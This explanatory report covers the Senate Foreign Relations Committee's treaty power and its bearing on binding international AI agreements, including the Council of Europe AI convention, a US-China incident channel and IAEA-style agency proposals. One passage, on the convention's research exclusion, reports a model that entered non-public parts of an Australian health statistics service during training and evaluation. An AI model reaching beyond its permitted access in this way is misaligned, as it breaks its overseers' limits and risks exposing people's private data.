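# The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's treaty power and binding international agreements on AI

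## How the United States joins international agreements, and what the committee decides

The United States can accept international rules about artificial intelligence (AI) in several legal forms, but only a treaty needs a two-thirds vote of the Senate. Article II of the Constitution lets the president make treaties with the Senate's "advice and consent", and the Senate first sends each treaty to its Committee on Foreign Relations. Presidents also make binding agreements without that vote, under ordinary laws, under earlier treaties or on their own constitutional authority. They can also make political commitments, which create no legal duty.

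Most modern treaties bind a country only once it has exchanged or deposited a formal instrument of ratification, according to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide for Congress. Signing the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024 therefore did not by itself make the United States a party. An executive agreement, meaning any binding agreement made without the Senate's treaty vote, can take effect on signature, but the president needs some legal authority to make it.

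In international law, the word "treaty" covers any binding agreement between states. American lawyers use the word only for agreements that go to the Senate for advice and consent, so a treaty under international law can be an executive agreement under U.S. law.

### From negotiation to ratification

The president negotiates treaties. In August 1789, George Washington went to the Senate to ask for advice on treaties with the Southern Indians, and observers reported that he vowed never to return in person for that purpose. Later presidents stopped asking for the Senate's advice during negotiations, and the Supreme Court has since described the power to negotiate as the president's alone. The Senate therefore normally receives a finished text.

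Once the president submits a signed treaty, the Senate refers it to the Foreign Relations Committee and usually agrees at the same time to lift the secrecy that its rules impose on treaties. The committee can then report the treaty to the full Senate favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or it can do nothing, according to *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a procedural guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service.

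Unlike a bill, a treaty does not die when the two-year Congress ends. Under Senate Rule XXX, proceedings on treaties stop at the end of a Congress and start afresh in the next one, with the treaty still before the committee. If the committee has already reported a treaty but the Senate has not finished floor action, the treaty goes back to the committee, which must report it again. A treaty remains pending until the Senate makes a final decision on it or agrees to return it to the president.

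As a result, some treaties wait for decades. The United States ratified the Genocide Convention in 1988, forty years after its adoption. A maritime boundary agreement with Cuba went to the Senate in 1978, and Mulligan notes that as of 2023 the executive branch was still applying it provisionally through a series of two-year executive agreements.

A treaty the committee reports goes onto the Executive Calendar, the list of treaties and nominations ready for the floor, where it must stay for one day unless senators waive the requirement. The majority leader can then move to take up that treaty, and opponents cannot filibuster the motion. Senators first consider the text and may amend it, though they often skip this stage by unanimous consent. They then vote on a resolution of ratification rather than on the treaty itself. This resolution gives the Senate's advice and consent and includes any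 conditions the Senate attaches.

Debate on the resolution can continue indefinitely unless the Senate invokes cloture, a vote to end it. Except on nominations, cloture generally takes three fifths of all senators, or 60 when no seat is vacant. After cloture, the Senate can consider the resolution for at most 30 more hours. A treaty with 67 firm supporters already has the votes for cloture, so a filibuster would mostly just use up floor time.

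In the final vote, a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators present and voting. If all 100 vote, that means 67 votes, and 34 senators can block it. *An executive resolution authorizing the en bloc consideration in Executive Session* (2026), from the vote-tracking site Yeas & Nays, records a roll call on 3 December 2026, when the Senate had 53 Republicans, 45 Democrats and two independents. With full attendance in that Senate, a treaty backed by every Republican would still need 14 other votes, and one backed by every Democrat and independent would need 20 Republicans. Absences lower the number of votes needed. Thirteen senators missed that roll call, and a treaty would have needed 58 votes from the remaining 87.

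The backlog exists partly because the Senate needs a two-thirds vote both to approve a treaty and to postpone one indefinitely, which would dispose of it for good. If 55 senators favour a treaty and 45 oppose it, neither side has the 67 votes it needs, and the treaty remains pending.

If the resolution passes, the president may ratify the treaty, and the United States then deposits its instrument of ratification or exchanges it with the other party.

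### Conditions on consent

The Senate has lost most of its part in negotiations and now gives its advice mainly through conditions. A reservation changes what the United States accepts, and the other party has to agree to it. An understanding states how the United States interprets a provision without changing the provision itself. A declaration states the Senate's position on a broader matter the treaty raises. The Senate also attaches procedural requirements, such as the certifications it required from the president when it approved Finland's and Sweden's entry into NATO.

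The president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting the Senate's conditions. This gives senators in the middle considerable power, because a condition needs only a simple majority while the treaty needs two thirds. A few undecided senators can determine whether a treaty reaches 67 votes, and a reservation is an obvious thing for them to request in return for their support.

Senators can go further and amend the text, but then every other party must accept the change. This worked with the Jay Treaty in the 1790s. The Senate insisted on suspending an article that let Britain restrict American trade in the West Indies, and Britain ratified the treaty without objection. Getting dozens of parties to accept a change would be much harder.

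The Senate also has to set its conditions before a treaty is ratified. It often requires the executive branch to keep to the understanding of the treaty that the president and the Senate shared at the time of consent. In 1901, the Supreme Court held that a Senate resolution reinterpreting a treaty after ratification had no legal significance.

### Agreements without a two-thirds vote

Treaties dominated the early decades of American diplomacy. Since the Second World War era they have made up less than 7 percent of US international agreements, according to scholarship that the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) cites. Nearly everything else is an executive agreement of some kind. The forms differ in what authorises them and in who can end them:

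| Form | Source of authority | Examples | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Consent of two thirds of senators present, then ratification by the president | North Atlantic Treaty, Chemical Weapons Convention | In modern practice, the president |
| Congressional-executive agreement | An ordinary law, before or after the negotiation | The North American trade agreements of 1992 and 2020 | The statute may say; where it is silent, presidents claim the power |
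| Agreement under an earlier treaty | A treaty that the Senate has already approved | The Guantanamo Bay naval base, under a treaty of 1903 | Depends on the underlying treaty |
| Sole executive agreement | The president's own constitutional powers | Vietnam Peace Agreement of 1973 | The president |
| Non-binding instrument | The executive branch claims authority without a vote | Helsinki Accords of 1975 | The president |

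Most executive agreements are congressional-executive agreements, and Congress authorized most of those in advance. The CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets the executive branch make data-sharing agreements with foreign governments that meet detailed requirements, including privacy protections. Congress can instead approve a finished agreement, or combine the two approaches, as it did with trade promotion authority, a law that lapsed in 2021. That law set negotiating objectives and required consultation throughout, and in return promised a fast-track vote on the agreement and its implementing legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) also describes "report-and-wait" laws, which require the executive branch to send Congress an agreement's text and wait a set time before the agreement takes effect.

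This route is attractive for AI agreements because it requires fewer senators. An ordinary law usually needs 60 senators to end debate, unless it has a fast track, while a treaty needs 67 if all 100 vote. The law also needs a majority of the House, whose cooperation an agreement may need anyway if it calls for money or new domestic rules.

Sole executive agreements have a firm legal basis where the Constitution gives the president a power outright, such as recognising foreign governments, and where Congress has long acquiesced, as with settling claims against other states. That basis weakens as the agreements approach Congress's own powers, which include regulating commerce. Courts have held that a sole executive agreement yields to a conflicting federal statute on a matter within those powers. A president could probably use one to promise that federal agencies would share information about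 AI, but the legal basis for a promise to restrict what private companies build would be much weaker.

Some recent agreements fit none of the usual categories. The Obama administration argued that it could join an anti-counterfeiting agreement partly because existing statutes already allowed it to carry the agreement out, although none of them authorised new agreements. Mulligan reports that it made a similar argument for the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, while Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, classify Paris as a sole executive agreement. Critics of the Obama administration's theory say that the power to implement an agreement does not include the power to make one.

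Non-binding instruments, such as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, avoid the argument over legal authority almost entirely. The Supreme Court has never addressed where the president's power to make them comes from. They can matter a great deal politically, but a government that breaks one does not break any law.

### Who picks the form

The State Department makes the first choice, under a process that it calls the Circular 175 procedure after a circular of 1955. Officials weigh eight factors:

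1. how far the agreement involves commitments or risks for the nation as a whole;
2. whether the parties intend it to affect state laws;
3. whether it can take effect without further legislation;
4. past US practice with similar agreements;
5. the preference of Congress;
6. how much formality the agreement calls for;
7. its duration, and any need to conclude it quickly;
8. general international practice with similar agreements.

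The procedure does not specify how much weight each factor carries, which observers say leaves the department wide discretion. It also provides for consulting congressional leaders and committees on significant agreements, but only "as appropriate".

The United States has usually handled arms control, mutual defence, extradition and human rights by treaty, and trade by ordinary law. An AI agreement could fit either pattern. Limits on the most powerful AI systems for security reasons look like arms control, while common technical rules for AI products look more like trade.

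No court has held that executive agreements are fully interchangeable with treaties, or said which agreements must go to the Senate. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement argued that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court held in 2001 that this was a political question, not one for judges. Bruce Ackerman and David Golove argued in 1995 that an ordinary law is a complete alternative to a treaty. Laurence Tribe replied that year that significant agreements need the approval of two thirds of the Senate. John Yoo later took a middle position, arguing that Congress can approve commercial agreements by statute but that arms control requires a treaty. If Yoo is right, whether an AI agreement needs a two-thirds Senate vote would depend largely on whether lawyers classify it as commerce or arms control.

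Some senators would rather settle the matter by statute. On 28 January 2026, John Barrasso of Wyoming and 23 other Republicans introduced the *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* in the Senate. The bill would class any agreement to join or rejoin an international climate accord as a treaty, and would forbid federal spending to carry one out without the Senate's advice and consent. Its target was the Paris Agreement, which President Obama never sent to the Senate. DiGiacomo-Rapp (2026) reported in *GOP bill would require Senate approval for climate deals* that the sponsors feared a future Democratic administration would rejoin the agreement. One sponsor is James Risch of Idaho, whom the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Committee Membership* page lists as chairman.

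The bill went to Risch's own committee, and the legislative tracker Congress Docket lists no action since (*No Climate Treaties Act of 2026*, 2026). To become law, it would have to pass both houses and avoid or override a presidential veto, and a later Congress could repeal it. The spending ban is the stronger half, because Congress controls appropriations whatever the courts decide about forms of agreement. Senators could write the same bill about AI, since nothing in the drafting is specific to climate.

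Congress has had more success demanding information. Since 19 September 2023 the Secretary of State has had to send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees a monthly list of new international agreements, with their texts and a detailed account of the legal authority for each. The duty covers non-binding instruments for the first time, if they could reasonably have a significant effect on US foreign policy or if they are the subject of a written communication between the Secretary and a leader of either committee. The State Department must also publish most of this material within 120 days. The non-binding category has a large gap because it excludes instruments that rest on defence or intelligence authorities, so an AI arrangement between militaries could go unreported.

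Compliance is in dispute. In March 2026 the legal publication Lawfare sued the State Department over missing texts of international agreements, including those on deportations to El Salvador and a minerals investment fund with Ukraine, according to CREW (2026), the watchdog group representing Lawfare. On 31 August a federal court rejected most of the government's motion to dismiss. The ruling lets the case proceed to the merits (Anderson 2026, *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements*).

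### What "binding" can mean

People who ask for binding AI rules may want a duty that other countries can invoke, a rule that American courts will enforce, or a commitment that lasts past the next election. An agreement can provide one of these without the others.

A duty under international law is the easiest to create. Treaties and executive agreements both create one, whatever their status in US law. If an agreement requires new legislation and Congress does not pass it, the United States is in default towards the other parties and must still do what it agreed to do.

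American courts can enforce a treaty provision directly only if it is self-executing, meaning that it becomes federal law on ratification without a further statute. When the Senate consents to a treaty, it can settle this question by stating that the treaty is not self-executing. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the president had ordered state courts to honour a non-self-executing treaty obligation. The Supreme Court held that the order was not federal law and could not displace Texas's procedural rules. The Court said that Congress is responsible for turning such an obligation into domestic law.

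Lower courts have said that treaties cannot spend money on their own, and have suggested that they cannot create crimes or raise taxes either. So a treaty that required prison terms for unlicensed AI training, or a US contribution to an inspection agency, would need implementing legislation from both houses as well as the 67 votes in the Senate. Congress has broad power to pass such legislation. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law carrying out a treaty on migratory birds, even though the subject might otherwise have belonged to the states. Congress can also override a self-executing treaty by passing a later statute, because courts apply whichever of the two is more recent.

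Making an agreement last is the hardest part. The Constitution sets out how to make treaties but not how to leave them. Congress ended four treaties with France by statute in 1798, and through the 19th century Congress and the president generally treated withdrawal as a shared power. In the 20th century presidents increasingly acted alone. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices called the dispute a political question. A district court used the same reasoning in 2002 to dismiss a challenge to President George W. Bush's exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

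In 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, declaring that only the president can decide to withdraw from a treaty and that Congress could not even require 120 days' notice. Courts have not gone that far. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues for a "mirror image" rule, which no court has adopted. Under this rule, leaving an agreement would take the same kind of approval as joining it, so a president would need Congress or two thirds of the Senate to quit a treaty.

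Recent practice contradicts Koh's view. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced, without consulting the Senate, that the United States was leaving the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously. The 67-vote threshold thus makes a treaty hard to join but, for now, no harder for a president to leave than many lesser agreements. However, Nevitt and Patel argue that the Senate's 1992 consent never expired, and that a future president could therefore rejoin the convention without a new vote.

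## What the United States has already agreed on AI

The United States has signed but not ratified a binding convention on AI, and it has made a looser arrangement with China that needed no vote in Congress.

### The Council of Europe convention

The United States signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The United States is an observer, not a member.

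The convention covers AI systems throughout their life cycle, wherever they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties must "adopt or maintain" measures that put into effect principles including transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. People whose rights an AI system has significantly affected must have a way to complain, and enough information to contest a decision. Governments must also assess and reduce risks, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

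These duties leave each government wide discretion. Because the convention uses the word "maintain," a country can argue that its existing laws are enough. The convention does not limit how powerful a model can be or provide for inspectors. Each party reports on its own performance to a conference of the parties, first within two years of joining, and keeps its own oversight bodies.

Article 3 requires every party to apply the convention to its public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. A party must also address the risks from other private activity, but it can choose whether to apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can amend the declaration later.

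According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. The EU will do the same through its AI Act for companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Ukraine chose to take other measures instead but did not specify them. The database lists no American declaration, so the United States can still choose either option if it ratifies.

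Article 3 also has three exclusions. The convention does not cover national defence. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

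The research exclusion matters most for frontier AI, because the leading companies keep their strongest models in-house for some time. The exception for testing could still bring some incidents under the convention. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports OpenAI's account of a model that entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during internal training and evaluation in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. A government could argue that the convention covered such an exercise because it had the potential to interfere with privacy.

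American negotiators did much to shape Article 3. According to press reports from the time, the United States, supported by Britain, Canada and Israel, asked for a convention that would bind only public bodies unless a state chose to go further. The European Commission wanted to include companies from the start. The final text accommodates both positions. The United States also wanted a wide exemption for national security, and largely got one.

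### Why the convention binds nobody yet

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait.

In October 2026 the Dutch database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. Nobody had ratified the convention by November 2025, so the web pages that give that month as its entry into force are wrong. Even if four more signatories, three of them member states, ratified in December 2026, the convention could not take effect before April 2027.

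Signing a treaty without ratifying it creates only a small duty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat its "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, which has been before the Senate since 1971, but it accepts much of it as customary law. In practice the duty rules out very little here, and the 2024 signature does not require the United States to set up complaint procedures, write reports or assess the risks of any AI system.

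A president can end even this duty with a letter. President Clinton signed the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court without the Senate's involvement, and in 2002 the Bush administration, also without the Senate, told the United Nations that the United States did not intend to join the court.

International records of signatures and ratifications do not track domestic steps, so they do not show whether any president has sent the AI convention to the Senate or which legal form American officials had in mind when they signed it.

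The closest precedent for the Council of Europe's AI convention is its convention on cybercrime. The United States signed the cybercrime convention in November 2001, President Bush submitted it to the Senate in 2003, and the Senate gave its consent in August 2006. A president who wanted to avoid a Senate vote on the AI convention could instead point to existing statutes, as the Obama administration did for the anti-counterfeiting agreement. The AI convention's requirement that parties "adopt or maintain" measures would support that argument, which is disputed.

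If the convention went to the Senate, senators would have less freedom than usual to attach conditions, because it forbids all reservations except one that lets a federal country adjust its obligations to the division of powers between its central government and its states. Senators could still attach understandings, and they could require the president to choose "other appropriate measures" for private companies. That requirement would probably win over some opponents of AI regulation, but it would remove most of what the convention could require of American AI developers.

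### The incident channel with China

The United States and China reached their arrangement much faster. Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the coming talks as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. Economic officials met in New York shortly before Xi's visit to Washington and discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

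Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Hours later, the White House released a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents.

The United States and China published different accounts of their AI dialogue. The American account, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the next exchange will occur "by November 2026". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". According to CBS News' *Trump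 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese list, which has three sentences on AI, uses "AI" throughout.

According to EconoTimes, neither government has publicly explained what counts as an incident, who answers the crisis line or what the other side should do after a warning. Its report cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The lack of shared criteria seems the most serious gap, since a crisis line is meant to prevent that mistake.

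The leaders also disagreed about regulation. Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi said the technology must develop under human control, the same site reported in *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). They took much the same positions when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for more coordination to prevent AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

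It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a date for one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting would itself advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, he instead told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

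Nothing in the published wording looks legally binding. A text binds states under international law only if they meant it to, and courts look for evidence of that intention in its terms and in how the parties made it. The two separate announcements use different names for the forum and set no duty that anyone could break, so they are poor evidence of such an intention.

An agreement to set up a crisis line can be binding without the Senate's consent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 through a memorandum, an executive agreement that took effect on signature. The memorandum specified the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and committed each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Trump and Xi could set up an AI crisis line the same way, though a promise that American companies would report incidents to the government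 would probably need a statute.

### How the two cases compare

| | Council of Europe convention | US-China incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Rights, remedies and risk management; defence excluded | Warnings about AI incidents, with "incident" undefined |
| Legal force for the United States | A duty not to defeat its purpose | None apparent |
| Speed | Talks from 2022, signature in 2024, still not in force | About four months from the May summit to the announcement |
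| How to leave | A letter now; three months' notice after ratification | Stop using the channel |

Washington and Beijing agreed on the channel quickly, partly because it left out the hard questions. Negotiators at the Council of Europe in Strasbourg spent about two years on questions such as whether the rules cover private companies and what counts as national security. Washington and Beijing have yet to publicly settle the equivalent questions.

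The convention and the channel differ less in how easily they can be abandoned than their legal status suggests. If the United States ratified the convention, a later president could, on current practice, withdraw on three months' notice without asking the Senate. That withdrawal would at least be public and dated, whereas the channel could lapse unannounced if one side stopped answering. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal among the pressures on the relationship that the channel depends on. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military use, but he was stating only one government's intent.

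The convention excludes defence and most research on unreleased models, the areas where a US-China incident seems most likely to begin. The channel might cover both, but it gives neither government a right to information.

### What the committee has done

None of the arrangements with China needed the Foreign Relations Committee's approval. Congress should still receive any written text under the 2023 reporting law, although the understanding on military AI might fall within that law's exception for defence.

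The committee's work on AI has focused more on competition with China than on international agreements. In December 2025 its East Asia subcommittee held a hearing on countering China's challenge to American leadership in AI. Senators can also legislate on technology through ordinary bills, such as the US Tech PATH Act of June 2026, but such a bill cannot by itself commit another country to anything.

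The committee can move bills quickly when its parties agree. On 17 June 2026 it approved 22 in a single voice vote, according to the transcript of its *Business Meeting* (2026). Risch, the chairman, highlighted several aimed at China's human rights record and its conduct towards Taiwan. The senior Democrat, Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, said the committee had passed 50 bills since the previous year and that it would be nice to get some of them to the floor. A bill authorising an AI agreement could also clear the committee and then stall before reaching the floor.

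At its meeting on 1 December 2026, the committee considered only nominations and Foreign Service promotions, and no treaties or bills, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Readout* (2026). It approved Bessent, by 13 votes to 8, as the American governor of the International Monetary Fund and several development banks. It did not vote on what he had told the public about military AI eleven days earlier.

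## An international AI agency modelled on the IAEA

The usual model for an international AI inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that governments do not divert it to weapons. The United States joined when the agency was founded in 1957, through a treaty and then an ordinary law. It did not accept the agency's wider inspections on its own territory until 2009, and then with a broad exception for national security.

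### What the IAEA can do

A government declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras. The agency's founding text, the United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957), gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" that they need. But this right applies only where the agency assists a project or the parties have asked for these checks, which the agency calls safeguards.

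A country can belong to the IAEA without admitting inspectors. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises do not have to, though the United States opens some civilian sites to inspection under a voluntary agreement that took effect in 1980. When India ratified the IAEA's Statute in 1957, it warned that safeguards tied to aid would subject smaller states to inspection and exempt the great powers. An AI agency that inspected only countries dependent on imported chips would invite the same complaint.

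Inspectors report a breach to the agency's director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, which now has 35 member countries. If the board finds a breach, it tells the country to correct it and reports the breach to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the country does not comply, the board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for materials back, and the members can suspend the country's privileges by a two-thirds vote.

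The IAEA cannot fine anyone, impose trade sanctions or close a plant. The Security Council can impose sanctions, as it did on Iran in December 2006, ten months after the IAEA's board reported Iran to it. But the United States and China can each veto Security Council sanctions. If an AI agency were built the same way, it could publicly find either country in breach, and that country could then veto any sanctions.

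### The Senate and the Statute

Eisenhower asked for the Senate's consent on 22 March in his *Special Message to the Congress Requesting Ratification of the Statute* (1957). The Foreign Relations Committee and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held four days of hearings in May, according to the catalogue entry for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957).

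By then the White House was worried about resistance. *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (Goodpaster, 1957) recorded senators' objections and the answers of Admiral Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Critics called the agency a giveaway that would help other countries build bombs. They also feared that Communist China could join, or that members would later amend the treaty against American interests. Strauss answered that other countries would get the bomb anyway, and that the treaty at least offered a means of inspecting them. He added that the United States could leave at any time on due notice and that no amendment could bind it unless it ratified the change.

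The Statute does not support those last two assurances. A member could leave only after five years, unless it was unwilling to accept an amendment. An amendment takes effect for every member once two thirds of them have accepted it.

Time's *Foreign-Aid Victory* reported that the Foreign Relations Committee approved membership but added a condition on amendments despite State Department protests. The condition requires the president to submit every amendment to the Senate, and it requires the United States to leave the agency if members adopt one that the Senate has formally refused. The Senate consented with that condition on 18 June. Eisenhower signed the ratification on 29 July, a little over four months after submitting the treaty (Eisenhower 1957, *Remarks at Ceremony Following Ratification of the Statute*).

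Congress still had to pass a law to implement US membership. The International Atomic Energy Agency Participation Act of 28 August 1957, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, authorises American representatives to vote as the president instructs, and it authorises money for the US share of the agency's expenses. Both authorities end if the Senate refuses an amendment to the agency's statute and notifies the president. This gives the Senate a say over withdrawal that it has lost for most treaties. If a failed two-thirds vote counts as a refusal, 34 senators could force the United States out of the agency.

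The Senate has never used this power, and the amendments have not been contentious. It approved a larger board by 80 votes to 0 in March 1962, in a vote that also covered the World Meteorological Organization (Voteview, 1962). In his *Message to the Senate Transmitting an Amendment to the Statute* (1985), Reagan asked for consent to increase the designated board seats from nine to ten. The Senate agreed by 97 votes to 0 in September 1988, more than three years later (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 732*, 1988).

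An AI agency could not wait that long to update its technical rules. Many proposals would regulate models according to training compute, the number of calculations used to train them. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025). The IAEA Statute offers a solution, because it lets the agency's board add to the list of special fissionable materials without an amendment. Senators who approved a similar power for an AI agency would have to accept later changes that they could not vote on, which was one of senators' main fears in 1957.

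### Wider inspections, with an exception

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared material. The agency responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol. Governments that accept it must declare more of their nuclear activity, including some research and equipment manufacturing, and must let inspectors visit more places at short notice.

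The United States signed its own version in June 1998, and President George W. Bush sent it to the Senate in May 2002. The Senate consented on 31 March 2004. The government also needed legislation to carry out the protocol, which Congress passed nearly three years later, in December 2006, as part of a law on nuclear cooperation with India. The protocol took effect on 6 January 2009, more than ten years after the United States signed it.

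The American protocol follows the model text but adds a national security exclusion. The United States can refuse access to "activities with direct national security significance", and to places and information associated with them. It alone decides when the exclusion applies. At sites it does open, it can also use "managed access" to limit what inspectors see, for example by covering equipment.

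In 2006, Senator John Ensign of Nevada proposed an amendment to ensure that nobody used IAEA inspection equipment for espionage. The Senate rejected it by 71 votes to 27, with 23 Republicans and four Democrats in favour, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 267*.

The exclusion limited the IAEA's work fairly little, because everyone already knew that the United States had nuclear weapons and nobody expected inspectors to look for them. In AI, the same exclusion could keep inspectors from much of what they would want to see. Businesses and armed forces use the same chips and sometimes the same models, so a government could plausibly claim that many of its largest data centres have national security significance. China would presumably want the same exclusion.

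### What the proposed AI agencies would do

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency they proposed would inspect the largest projects, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers used their systems.

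Altman's specific requests to the Security Council in September 2026 were more modest. He asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing safety incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Governments could agree to all three without creating an inspectorate.

Several of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review are closer to Altman's 2023 idea. The campaign group PauseAI wants a treaty that sets up an international AI safety agency. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a UN treaty with an organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research. Some plans would also have governments build the most powerful models in a joint laboratory, which goes well beyond what the IAEA does.

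Robert Trager and colleagues would instead have an international organisation certify countries. To be certified, a country would have to enforce the agency's standards at home and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. This plan needs fewer foreign inspectors inside private companies, and the trade restrictions would give countries a reason to join. The plan would also look more like a trade agreement, which Congress usually approves by ordinary law.

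Scholefield and colleagues recommend a "conditional" treaty that relies mostly on national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. These institutes would set a compute threshold and examine models above it during development. If they judged a model's risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to pause the model's development. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and both the United States and China would need to join. An international body might conduct inspections to reduce suspicion between countries, but each government would enforce the rules at home.

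The plans that company leaders published in 2026 gave the US government a larger role. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each called for outside testing before release and for a single US-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to dangerous models (Constantin, 2026, *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). Amodei wanted a federal agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a release. Congress could create such an agency by ordinary law. In September, OpenAI also called for a US-led coalition to coordinate global standards (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*).

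Britain has chosen a different forum, the G20 group of major economies, which it chairs in 2027. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 works mainly through leaders' declarations, so the compact would probably be non-binding, which would let a US president endorse it without the Senate's consent.

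### The Security Council meeting

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. The next day, the Security Council met at France's request to discuss AI and heard from Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face.

Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said the world must regulate AI as it had regulated the atom.

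Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that countries should be free to choose their AI technology and urged them to promote open-source models. In the remarks that ABC News reported, he did not take up the idea of an inspectorate either.

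Two days later, the White House announced the incident channel with China. The administration was evidently willing to make a bilateral arrangement with no inspectors or new institution. It would have to reverse its stated position before the Senate could vote on an AI version of the IAEA.

### A worked example: inspecting an American data centre

Suppose that a later president agreed to an AI agency whose inspectors could enter large data centres in the United States, count the chips and check records of training runs. The government would need several kinds of authority to carry out that promise:

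| Part of the plan | What the United States would need |
|---|---|
| A duty to admit international inspectors | A treaty, or an agreement that Congress authorises by law |
| Company reports on chips and training runs | An ordinary law |
| Entry when an owner refuses | An ordinary law that provides for warrants |
| Penalties for obstruction or false reports | An ordinary law |
| The US share of the agency's budget | An authorising law, then money from Congress each year |

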